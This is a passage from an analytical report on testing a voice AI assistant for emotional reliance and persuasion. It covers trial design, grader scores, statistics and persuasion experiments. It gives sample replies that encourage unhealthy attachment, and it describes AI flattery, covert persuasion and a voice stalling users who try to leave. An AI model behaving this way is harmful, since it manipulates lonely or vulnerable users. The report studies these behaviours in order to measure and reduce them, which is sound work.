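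Because the trial could harm the lonely group, it makes sense to start with the general sample and admit lonely participants only if the first few weeks show no signs of harm. Participants should know from the start when they will lose the voice, and have someone to contact if they find that hard. The developer would probably have to exclude people at immediate risk of suicide, so the trial would provide no evidence about them, although some of them will use the product.

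The developer should write down the stopping rules before the trial begins, and people who don't work on the product should apply them. If a participant reports thoughts of self-harm, or says they are losing sleep or skipping work to talk to the voice, a clinician contacts them and can end their access. The whole trial stops if one group is doing clearly worse than the others.

The definition of "clearly" needs some care. If the developer checks the results every week for four weeks and stops at the first difference that passes the 5 percent threshold, the chance of stopping a harmless voice is about 13 percent, not 5. Statisticians usually correct for this by requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks. When testing for a suspected harm, a developer might reasonably tolerate more false alarms than usual, since the consequence of one is a delayed product.

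A trial like this would take about three months: two weeks of recruitment, four weeks of use, a follow-up a month later and two weeks of analysis. GPT-4o's external red teaming took nearly four months, so a trial could run alongside work of that length. But the voice has to be nearly finished when the trial begins, and developers keep changing a model until shortly before release.

A developer could settle the voice and its manner early and keep working on other features, such as web search or response to background noise. If the manner had to change later, a short experiment could check whether people find the final version warmer or more human than the one in the trial. If they do, the trial's results no longer apply to the product, and at least part of the trial needs repeating.

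## Scoring the model's replies for emotional reliance

A trial lasting several weeks needs a voice that is nearly finished. Scoring the model's replies automatically is much quicker, so a developer can repeat it whenever the model changes. It checks only whether the replies would encourage an unhealthy attachment.

### From a policy to a score

The developer first writes a policy defining which replies encourage unhealthy attachment. Clinicians helped OpenAI define such attachment and decide how ChatGPT should respond to it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. The developer then collects difficult prompts and has the model reply to each. A second language model, the grader, checks each reply for content the policy forbids. The not_unsafe score is the share of replies without such content, so a score of 0.9 means the grader flagged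 one reply in ten.

Suppose Ruth, the nurse, tells her assistant, "Anne's invited me to Sunday lunch, but I'd rather stay in and talk to you. You're the only one who gets it." A reply such as "Then stay in. I understand you in a way Anne never will" would fail because it sets the model up as a rival to her sister and encourages her to skip the lunch. A passing reply would be, "It makes sense that talking helps after a night shift, but it can't replace seeing Anne. Does lunch feel like too much this week?"

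Other replies are harder to classify. The reply "Staying in sounds restful. What shall we talk about?" makes no claim about Anne but goes along with Ruth's withdrawal. Two careful people could disagree about how to score it, so the policy needs a rule for such cases. The reply "I can't help with that" would pass because it contains nothing forbidden, but it is a poor answer to a lonely person. A developer who looked only at this score could improve it by making the model colder.

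A prompt in these tests is often a long conversation. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI described its set of difficult prompts as "highly multiturn". OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds that the test conversations are typically very long and include undesirable replies from older models. The model under test writes only the next reply, and the grader scores only that reply. This is demanding because the model may have to change course after, for example, 40 turns in which its side of the conversation has been possessive.

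### The first scores, for text

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced the emotional reliance test. ChatGPT's default text model scored 0.507 in its August version and 0.976 after an update on October 3, which means the share of replies that failed fell from about one in two to about one in 40.

Some of that improvement comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. It built the test around cases where its existing models did not yet reply ideally, so the older version was likely to do badly. A model's replies also vary between attempts, so even the August version might have done better on a second run than in the conversations that led OpenAI to select those prompts. The failure rate on the test fell by 95 percent, whereas OpenAI estimated that its wider work on distressed users reduced inadequate replies by 65 to 80 percent.

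In November, OpenAI published new scores for the same two versions alongside the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant.

| Default text model | Score in the October card | Score in the November card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August version | 0.507 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5, October version | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | | 0.945 |

The August version gained 18 points between the two cards, so the test must have changed, as OpenAI had warned it might. Within the November card, failures rose about fourfold, from 1.4 percent to 5.5 percent for GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored 0.945. Comparing that score with the 0.976 published in October would understate the increase, because it implies an earlier failure rate of 2.4 percent. Scores are therefore comparable only within a single card, and it would be a mistake to compare any of these text scores with those for GPT-Live.

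### Two sets of prompts for voice

To test GPT-Live, OpenAI built one set of prompts from audio that users had agreed to share, with personal details removed. It transcribed each recording, generated the model's reply and graded the reply. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-Live received the recording or the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test could not show how the model responds to a user who sounds close to tears.

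For the second, synthetic set, OpenAI generated written prompts from its safety policies, converted them to speech and played them to the model. This is an easy way to turn a text test into a voice test, and it can cover situations too rare to find in recordings. It still has the weaknesses of synthetic speech that OpenAI acknowledged in 2024.

| Emotional reliance score | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
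|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded user audio | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic audio | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

On recorded audio, both new models scored lower on emotional reliance than on any of the other five categories. It was also the only category in which GPT-Live-1 scored below its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. On self-harm, for example, the score rose from 0.89 to 0.96. The lower score on emotional reliance is harder to dismiss because OpenAI built the test set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode handled poorly, which should have favoured the newer model.

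OpenAI attributes the difference between the sets to their content. The synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, and a high score suggests that the model has learned to handle them. The recordings are often more ambiguous, with longer histories and users who keep trying to steer the model. OpenAI says failures on them can be subtler and less severe, but still matter. For example, a synthetic prompt might be "Tell me you love me more than my husband does," while a recording might be 20 minutes of complaints about a rota, ending with "anyway, you're better company than this lot."

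This explanation is plausible, but the card has no examples or breakdown to support it. OpenAI could test this by comparing scores for short and long recordings, or by having people read the hardest recorded prompts aloud without their history. Another possible explanation is that the synthetic prompts resemble the model's safety training, since OpenAI may have written both from the same policies. In either case, the recorded set deserves more weight because its prompts came from people using the product.

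### Whether 0.82 is worse than 0.88

OpenAI says GPT-Live-1's drop from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant, but it does not report the number of prompts or the statistical test it used. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the models behave similarly or the evaluation had too few prompts to detect a difference.

If each model had answered its own random sample of *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference would be:

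√[(0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / *n*] = √(0.2532 / *n*)

A difference is significant at the usual 5 percent threshold when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a gap of 0.06, this requires:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.2532 / 0.06² ≈ 270 prompts per model

The published scores are rounded, so the true gap could be from 0.05 to 0.07. A gap of 0.05 would require about 390 prompts, and a gap of 0.07 about 200. If OpenAI used a test of this kind, its recorded set for emotional reliance probably had no more than a few hundred prompts.

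With 100 prompts per model, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 16 points worse to 4 points better for GPT-Live-1, so a non-significant result would not rule out a serious decline. A developer would need about 550 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 6-point fall. The gain from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic audio is larger and would be significant with only about 30 prompts per model.

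The calculation assumes independent samples, but the two models apparently answered the same prompts. A paired test, which compares the models prompt by prompt, would be more suitable. Only prompts that one model passes and the other fails help to show which model is better. Suppose there were 200 prompts, with these invented results.

| | GPT-Live-1 passes | GPT-Live-1 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice Mode passes | 160 | 16 |
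| Advanced Voice Mode fails | 4 | 20 |

Advanced Voice Mode passes 176 prompts (88 percent) and GPT-Live-1 passes 164 (82 percent). Their results differ on 20 prompts, and Advanced Voice Mode does better on 16 of those. If each model were equally likely to do better on each of the 20, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 time in 100. That is fairly strong evidence that GPT-Live-1 is worse. Treating the same results as independent samples would put the chance at about 9 in 100, and the difference would not be statistically significant.

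Pairing helps less when the models fail on largely different prompts. If Advanced Voice Mode alone passed 30 prompts and GPT-Live-1 alone passed 18, the scores would still be 88 and 82 percent, but a split that uneven would occur by chance roughly 1 time in 10. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that intervals based on paired samples made little difference in another analysis. Still, a developer who has run both models on the same prompts already has the data for a paired test. Publishing the four numbers in such a table would let readers check the conclusion.

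### Why the scores are not rates for ordinary use

A score of 0.82 means that GPT-Live-1 encouraged unhealthy attachment in 18 percent of the test's difficult cases, not in 18 percent of all conversations. OpenAI chose difficult prompts for both sets and did not weight them by how often users say such things, so the test does not show what share of conversations are this hard. If 1 conversation in 1,000 resembled the recorded prompts, and the model failed 18 percent of those, it would fail in 18 of every 100,000 conversations, plus any failures in other conversations. If 1 in 10,000 did, the figure would be about 2.

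OpenAI uses a separate method, called deployment simulation, to estimate before launch how often a model will produce problem replies in ordinary use. It takes past ChatGPT conversations without selecting difficult ones, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship text model at the time, OpenAI estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI tested the method on an existing model whose behaviour was known, the estimates were off by a median factor of 1.2.

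The simulation excludes multimodal conversations, presumably including voice. A developer could apply the same method to recordings from consenting users, but would need many recordings because, at a rate of 18 failures per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 would contain about two failures.

### Simulated conversations and newer scores

A fixed conversation can test only the model's next reply. In newer tests, another language model plays a difficult user and responds to whatever the tested model says, while a grader scores each of the tested model's replies. If the tested model says it looks forward to their talks, the simulated user can ask whether it misses her, and the model then has to answer a question that its own remark prompted.

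Scores on this test have gone down as well as up. In July 2026, OpenAI reported 0.857 for GPT-5.1 Thinking, 0.985 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 0.915 for GPT-5.5 and 0.953 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported 0.961 for an updated Sol and 0.989 for the model that the updated Sol replaced as ChatGPT's everyday text model. OpenAI did not consider the difference significant. By September, OpenAI had renamed the metric "safe". Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra improved on Sol for emotional reliance.

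OpenAI scores individual replies, which makes the results look better than if it scored whole conversations. At 0.961 per reply, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 55 percent chance of containing at least one failure if failures were independent. At 0.989, the chance would be 20 percent. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true figures should be lower. A developer could easily report the share of conversations with a failure as well.

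A separate test for teenagers is based on stricter rules, which forbid the model from presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI reports that the updated Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance in this test, which was not significantly different from earlier models' scores.

All of these newer scores are for text models. The July 2026 GPT-Live card has no simulated conversations or separate scores for teenagers. Its results apply only to the launch version, since OpenAI has published another card for GPT-Live-1.1.

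A small drop in a benchmark score may not carry over to real use. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.785 on the fixed prompts, down from 0.812 for its predecessor, but when OpenAI tested both with real users, the newer model did better on emotional reliance, with high statistical confidence. For GPT-5.1 Instant, both the benchmark and the user test suggested a decline, though the user evidence was weak. In August 2026, OpenAI again found no increase in undesirable replies among real users, despite Sol's lower score. GPT-Live-1's score of 0.82 is therefore a reason to look closely at live conversations, but it is weak evidence of what the developer will find.

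### How far to trust the grader

Graders make mistakes. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that grader problems caused some apparent failures in a test of attempts to bypass safeguards, and that people who checked failures in a self-harm test with images found false alarms. Neither the October 2025 addendum nor the GPT-Live card reports how often the emotional reliance grader agrees with clinicians.

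Grading errors distort a comparison between two models more when they depend on style than when they affect both models equally. Suppose the grader wrongly fails 2 percent of good replies from a formal model but 8 percent of good replies from a chatty one, because it misclassifies informal language as intimate. The scores of two equally safe models would then differ by about 6 points, the same as the gap between Advanced Voice Mode and GPT-Live-1. To rule this out, clinicians could label a few hundred replies without knowing which model wrote them, and the developer could report the grader's error rate for each model.

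### Benchmarks from outside researchers

The multi-turn test by Ibrahim and colleagues has the best published evidence that its results correspond to what people perceive. Three language models labelled the replies of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, so the results depend less on the quirks of one judge. The experiment with two versions of Gemini supports the test as a measure of anthropomorphism, but it involved only one model and doesn't show that a higher count leads to more emotional reliance.

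*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is the closest outside counterpart to OpenAI's test. Its authors drew on psychological theories and user data to define 31 companionship behaviours, wrote 368 prompts, and classified replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common than boundary-maintaining ones in all four models they tested. These categories improve on a simple pass or fail because graders would not have to score "I can't help with that" and a kind reply that mentions Anne as equally good. Kaffee and colleagues argue that users need both boundaries and emotional support. A reply that reinforces companionship is not necessarily harmful, so the share of reinforcing replies is not a failure rate.

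A third benchmark, *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), rewards nearly the opposite behaviour. It has language models talk to each other over many turns as friends or as a couple, and scores the quality of the relationship on 11 metrics. A model that plays a devoted partner convincingly might score well on this benchmark and badly on OpenAI's test. Developers who sell companions may care more about this benchmark, so an assessor should check which behaviour earns a high "companionship" score before citing it.

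Kirk and colleagues' steering trial and Shi and colleagues' transcript analysis come closer to linking a model's replies to effects on people. A developer could combine the two approaches by using its grader to score several versions of a voice, randomly assigning people to them, and checking whether worse-scoring versions produce more reliance.

### What a transcript leaves out

The reply to Ruth that passed might fail if someone scored it by listening, because a sigh before "it can't replace seeing Anne" could make Ruth feel guilty about going.

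Timing can also change what a reply means. GPT-Live can murmur "mhmm" while Ruth is saying that nobody else understands her. Ruth may hear this as agreement, but in a transcript it looks like filler, if it appears at all. A long pause before "you should go" may sound like reluctance.

The grader also scores each reply within one conversation, so it misses any dependence that builds over months of considerate questions. Simulated conversations help detect this dependence only if they continue across many sessions and the model keeps its memory between them.

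Finally, the score doesn't measure how Ruth responds. She might cancel lunch after a good reply, or go despite a bad one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment was strongest with a moderately friendly model, and many of that model's replies would probably pass a policy aimed at possessive or manipulative language. A developer could therefore raise a model's score to nearly 1 without making users much less attached.

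Grading the audio itself would cover tone and timing, but none of the benchmarks described here grades audio. OpenAI's check on whether GPT-4o is departing from its approved voice shows that software can assess some properties of speech while the model is talking. It is harder to assess whether a goodbye sounds hurt. The voice systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested failed to act on crying and fear in callers' voices, so a grader built on a similar model might miss the same cues.

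To test an audio grader, a developer could record replies that the text grader has passed, each in neutral, warm and wounded tones, and ask listeners which recordings would put pressure on a lonely user. The audio grader would be good enough if it agreed with the listeners about as often as they agreed with each other. In the meantime, people could listen to a random sample of the replies that the text grader has passed. If they found nothing wrong with the delivery in 300 replies, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 1 percent.

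## Measuring whether a spoken conversation changes opinions

A reply can pass every check for emotional reliance and still change how someone votes. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant about the pay offer her union is voting on, and it gives her six accurate reasons to accept. A grader looking for possessive or manipulative language would find nothing wrong. An assessor has to ask for her opinion before and after the conversation to find out whether it changed her mind, and compare any change with the change among people who talked to the assistant about something else.

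### OpenAI's study of GPT-4o's voice

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was and described the experiment in the August 2024 system card. More than 3,800 people took part, all from US states where three election forecasters rated the Senate race as likely, solid or safe for one party. OpenAI presumably chose these states so that the experiment could not tip a close election.

Some participants listened to a recorded clip and others had a conversation of several turns. In both formats, OpenAI compared GPT-4o with a human speaker. OpenAI measured the shift in participants' hypothetical party preferences, then measured it again a week later.

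GPT-4o's clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as human clips did, and its conversations shifted them 65 percent as much as human conversations did. A week later, OpenAI put the effect at 0.8 percent for AI conversations and −0.72 percent for AI clips. The negative figure, which suggests a slight shift away from the view the clips supported, is so small that it is probably noise. Participants who completed the follow-up then heard clips supporting the opposite view, to undo any lasting influence. Waiting until then made sense because an earlier debrief would have interfered with the one-week measurement.

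The effects of typed arguments from GPT-4o have lasted longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a typed conversation about UK policy remained after a month. Spoken arguments don't necessarily fade faster, though. People's party preferences are usually more settled than their views on a single policy, so they may return to where they were sooner whether the argument is spoken or typed.

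Red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud, and thought these might be more persuasive in an emotional or emphatic voice. OpenAI's system card includes no comparison between emphatic and neutral delivery.

### Why OpenAI rated voice low and text medium

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text, using thresholds it had set in advance under a risk framework that it has since changed. The text rating came from a different study, in which people read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it about selected political topics. OpenAI compared the effects on their opinions with those of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall than the professionals' articles, but it was more persuasive in three of the twelve comparisons, which put it marginally over the threshold for medium risk.

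The card does not explain what OpenAI counted as ahead, so it is unclear whether three out of twelve is a lot. If GPT-4o only needed a higher average, a model exactly as persuasive as the writers would be ahead about six times in twelve, so three would be a poor result. If each lead had to be statistically significant, an equally persuasive model would be ahead in three or more of the twelve only about 3 times in 1,000.

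OpenAI compared text and speech with different human benchmarks, so its two ratings do not show that speech persuades less than text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a professional article moves opinion by 3 points and a GPT-4o chatbot by 4, while a conversation with a person moves it by 10 and one with GPT-4o's voice by 6.5. The voice changes opinions more than the chatbot, even though the chatbot beats its benchmark and the voice falls well short of its own. Nothing in the card rules out this pattern.

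### What the card omits

The card's main omission is the absolute size of the effects. An AI effect 65 percent as large as a human's would be serious if a human conversation shifted party preference by 10 points, but would hardly matter if the human shift were 1 point. The card also gives no human figures for the one-week follow-up, so readers can't tell whether the AI's influence faded faster than a person's.

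It also doesn't give confidence intervals. Suppose OpenAI divided 3,800 people equally among the two AI groups, the two human groups and a comparison group, and asked them which of two parties they would vote for. With 760 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 5 points. If human conversations moved preferences by 10 points and AI conversations by 6.5, the 3.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow the margin, but by an unknown amount.

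The card describes the human partner in the conversations only as another human. Achieving 65 percent of that person's effect would be more impressive if they were a trained campaigner than if they were a stranger reading from notes.

### Typed AI against expert humans

Newer models are much more persuasive than people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders included ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

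The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

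| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. The AI's advantage therefore appeared in how much people gave as well as in their answers on a rating scale.

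The coached debaters did change opinions about as much as one version of the AI, which Hackenburg and colleagues limited to replies about as long as a debater's and made wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed opinions more.

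People rated the limited AI 7.5 points higher for humanlikeness, even though it persuaded them less. Making a system seem less human may therefore not make it less persuasive.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. This is relevant to OpenAI's worry about misplaced trust, because a spoken claim is probably harder to check than one that stays on the screen.

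*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that newer models outperformed an established human benchmark, in this case standard campaign advertisements. It tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A low rating for GPT-4o's voice in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about a voice built on a current model. GPT-Live can also draw facts from the larger model it consults, as well as from the model that produces the speech.

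### Whether speech slows the AI down

The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study wrote an average of 294 words per reply, which would take almost two minutes to say at a common speaking pace of 150 words a minute. Few people would listen to a voice assistant for that long without interrupting. If the AI persuades by delivering a lot of information quickly, it should be somewhat less persuasive in speech. This is an inference, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested only typed conversation.

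| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay before a typed reply | Time to say the reply at 150 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 second | 1 minute 58 seconds |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 22 seconds |

However, a voice would be less restricted than the limited AI, which had to send short messages and wait a minute and a half between them. A voice can give its short replies immediately. The limited AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation, which would take less than two and a half minutes to say. An AI that did half the talking in a 14-minute phone call would say about 1,050 words.

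The unlimited AI made about one claim every 52 words, and the limited one made about one every 29. At the first rate, the 1,050-word phone call would contain about 20 claims. At the second, it would contain about 36, almost as many as an unlimited typed conversation. Listeners might not be able to absorb that many, since they can't reread a sentence.

Shorter replies do not always persuade less. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI that argued people out of conspiracy beliefs, and asked one version to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. Its output fell from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, but its claims fell only from 26 to 18. There was no detectable loss of effect, whereas removing the facts did weaken the effect. Saying 588 words would take about four minutes, which is reasonable for a spoken conversation.

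On this evidence, the short replies people prefer in a voice product would limit its influence only if they also contained fewer facts, which would make the assistant less useful.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that spoken conversation differs from text in many ways besides speed. Rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more when people can hear each other, which could help a human persuader or a convincing AI voice. But they also cite large studies which found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and that a speaker on video was no more persuasive after adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening. If the second result applies to AI, GPT-Live's "mhmm" may make a conversation more pleasant without making its arguments more persuasive.

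### Experiments in which the AI spoke

Several experiments show that spoken AI can change opinions. In the largest, an AI phoned about 4,300 US adults and argued against each person's view on either defence spending or aid to the poor, using one of 14 synthetic voices. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that whether the voice sounded male or female made no meaningful difference. This result is stronger because the experiment used several voices.

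The Russian newspaper Век reports in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) that people moved on average towards the AI's position after calls of only two or three minutes. They moved more on defence than on aid to the poor. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. GPT-4o wrote the replies and other software handled the speech, so the calls did not test the expressive voice that OpenAI had studied in 2024.

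In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) gave people more time to talk. They asked 616 UK adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some participants then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views without getting a reply. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, to maintain that it had gone too far, or to take no particular position, but they did not instruct it to persuade anyone.

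Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI defended that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it defended the opposite one. They also moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when the AI had no assigned position. A developer who tests only whether a voice can persuade when instructed to would miss this last effect, which is arguably more relevant to a general assistant. The asymmetry may reflect the model's leanings, or there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far".

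In most conversations, the AI flattered people or avoided challenging them. This behaviour was not associated with any change in opinion, but people who encountered it felt more positive, thought the AI agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive. How persuaded people felt was therefore a poor guide to whether their opinions had changed.

Frantzi and colleagues describe their system as full-duplex because people could interrupt it, but unlike GPT-Live, it used one model to write replies and another to speak them. They limited each reply to roughly 90 words, and the two speakers together said only about 126 words a minute, including pauses. This rate is a useful check on the calculation for a 14-minute call because it suggests that a real conversation would contain fewer words than two people talking without a break.

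Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment, reported in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, in which GPT-5 argued against people's views over four turns. People rated their belief before and after the conversation, and also after each of GPT-5's messages. The 24 people in the audio group moved significantly further towards the AI's side than the control group. But judging by the published group sizes, the control group had only nine people, so this is weak evidence.

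Participants in the audio group could also read a transcript on the screen, and each clip lasted at most 30 seconds, enough for about 75 words. Adding speech did not stop the AI from persuading, but the study can't show whether the voice itself helped, or whether people would have changed their minds as much without the transcript.

In ratings taken during the conversations, about half of participants' beliefs barely moved, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted partly back. An assessor who asked only at the end would miss the larger earlier shift. But stopping a spoken conversation after every reply to ask for a rating would destroy the flow that a product like GPT-Live is built to provide. A slider that people can move while they listen might work better.

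Moore and colleagues also had 106 people bring a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. The typed AI shifted their views too. Personal decisions like these are closer than defence spending to what people might ask an assistant on the drive home, and the consequences for the individual could be larger.

### A trial of voice against text

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to speech or text and then compared the change in their opinions. Frantzi and colleagues call the evidence comparing voice agents with text agents sparse. No large trial appears to have made this comparison with a current speech-to-speech model.

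The trial would have to account for the difference in length between spoken and text replies. If the voice model gives short replies and the text model gives long ones, the trial compares the products as people would use them, but it can't separate the effect of speech from the effect of length. Using the same words in both isolates the effect of speech, but the replies may be unsuitable for a voice product. Both comparisons can be made with a control group and only three others, which receive long typed replies, short typed replies, and short spoken replies of the same kind.

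If one typed conversation moves opinion by 0.36 standard deviations and speech makes the effect a quarter larger, the trial has to detect a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 1,940 people per group for an 80 percent chance of finding it. Adjusting for people's original opinions could reduce that number considerably. In Frantzi and colleagues' control group, the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.94, so their original opinions accounted for most of the variation in their final ones.

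OpenAI's sample of 3,800 would probably have been large enough for a trial like this. The company already had text and voice versions of the same model, but it tested them in separate studies.

### One open argument and eight weeks of hints

A single conversation can change an opinion within minutes, so a short test measures persuasion much better than it measures attachment. But ordinary use might also change opinions slowly, in ways a single session would miss. For example, an assistant with a slight political slant could mention one argument this week and another the next, without ever seeming to argue for a position.

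Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change the political views of 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

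Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Disclosure does not explain why the open conversation did better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some people saw a card before chatting. It told them the chatbot would try to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the experiment's 60 policy issues. Simply labelling the chatbot had little effect. If disclosure weakens an argument, a covert argument should be stronger, other things being equal.

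The more likely explanation is that most people hardly ever discussed the policy. A chatbot can argue about a tax only if the user brings up something related to it, whereas a researcher can pay people to argue about it for ten minutes. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies for this reason. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the broader point that AI beats expert persuaders in studies, but there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside them. This is only moderately reassuring, because a shift of a point or two in public opinion would be hard to trace to a chatbot.

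Effects on opinion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Repetition could offset some of this fading, though nobody knows how much.

A rough calculation shows how far repeated conversations might move opinion. Suppose each weekly conversation adds 1 point and 40 percent of that remains after a month, in line with the typed GPT-4o conversations. If the effects add up and fade at a steady rate, opinion will have moved about 4 points after eight conversations and can never move much more than 5. In practice, later conversations would probably repeat earlier arguments and so add less.

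### Why attachment may build up when opinions do not

Ruth might mention the pay offer to her assistant twice in two months, but she greets it, confides in it and says goodbye to it after every shift. Each conversation could strengthen her attachment, whatever the topic. Colleagues, leaflets and the news also counter the assistant's influence on her opinion about pay, but she has nobody else to talk to in the car.

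This would explain how eight weeks could affect attachment a great deal and political opinions very little. It is a hypothesis, since no study has measured both in the same people over the same period. The rise in separation distress in Kirk and colleagues' trial fits this hypothesis, although much of the rise came when people were about to lose the model.

A humanlike AI voice has a daily opportunity to persuade people to keep using it. When someone tries to end a conversation, a remark such as "we were just getting somewhere" could keep them talking for another ten minutes. Experiments that measure opinions on tax or defence would not detect this influence. A developer could test for it by randomly varying how the voice responds when people try to leave, then comparing how long they stay and whether they later wish they had left sooner.

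Personal decisions also come up more often than policies. In the trial that Shi and colleagues analysed, more than 40 percent of the conversations in the personal group were about emotional support. People in those conversations may well ask whether to forgive a sister or turn down an invitation. A voice with a slight bias on such questions would have many more chances to influence people than the chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

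### Persuasion by a familiar voice

Attachment might make people easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. They caution that AI might therefore not be more persuasive than a trusted friend or doctor. The same effect could make an AI more persuasive to someone who has talked to it every day for a year.

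The existing evidence doesn't settle whether people are more easily persuaded by a model they have grown attached to. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, flattery and agreement made people feel better about GPT-4o but were not linked to any further change in opinion, which suggests that rapport alone adds little. But the conversations lasted only ten minutes, too short a time for attachment to form. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, people with warm models became somewhat more inclined to act on the model's advice, but the trial didn't compare the same argument from familiar and unfamiliar models.

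Apparently no published experiment has tested whether a voice persuades people more once they are attached to it. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o could not have tested this, because participants heard a clip of, or talked with, a voice they had no history with. The phone-call experiment had the same limitation.

A developer could add this test to a multi-week trial with little extra work. After four weeks with the same voice, all participants would hear a short case for a low-stakes local policy, such as closing a street to cars at weekends. Half would hear it from their usual voice, and half would hear the same words from a new voice that other listeners had rated as equally pleasant and clear. If the usual voice changed more minds, familiarity would have increased its influence.

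With 1,000 people in each half, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.125 standard deviations, roughly a third of the effect Velez and colleagues found for an open conversation.

A familiar voice may have an advantage because people are attached to it or simply because they find it easier to follow. The developer could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to a warm or a reserved voice at the start. By the fourth week, both groups would be equally used to their voice, but the warm group should be more attached to it. A larger advantage for the usual voice in the warm group would point to attachment, though detecting that difference between the groups would take several times as many people.

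The session should take place before participants learn when they will lose access to the voice, since sadness about losing it could affect how they respond. The developer would ask for their opinions again a month later, and only then play them the case for the other side.

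## Tracking emotional reliance after launch

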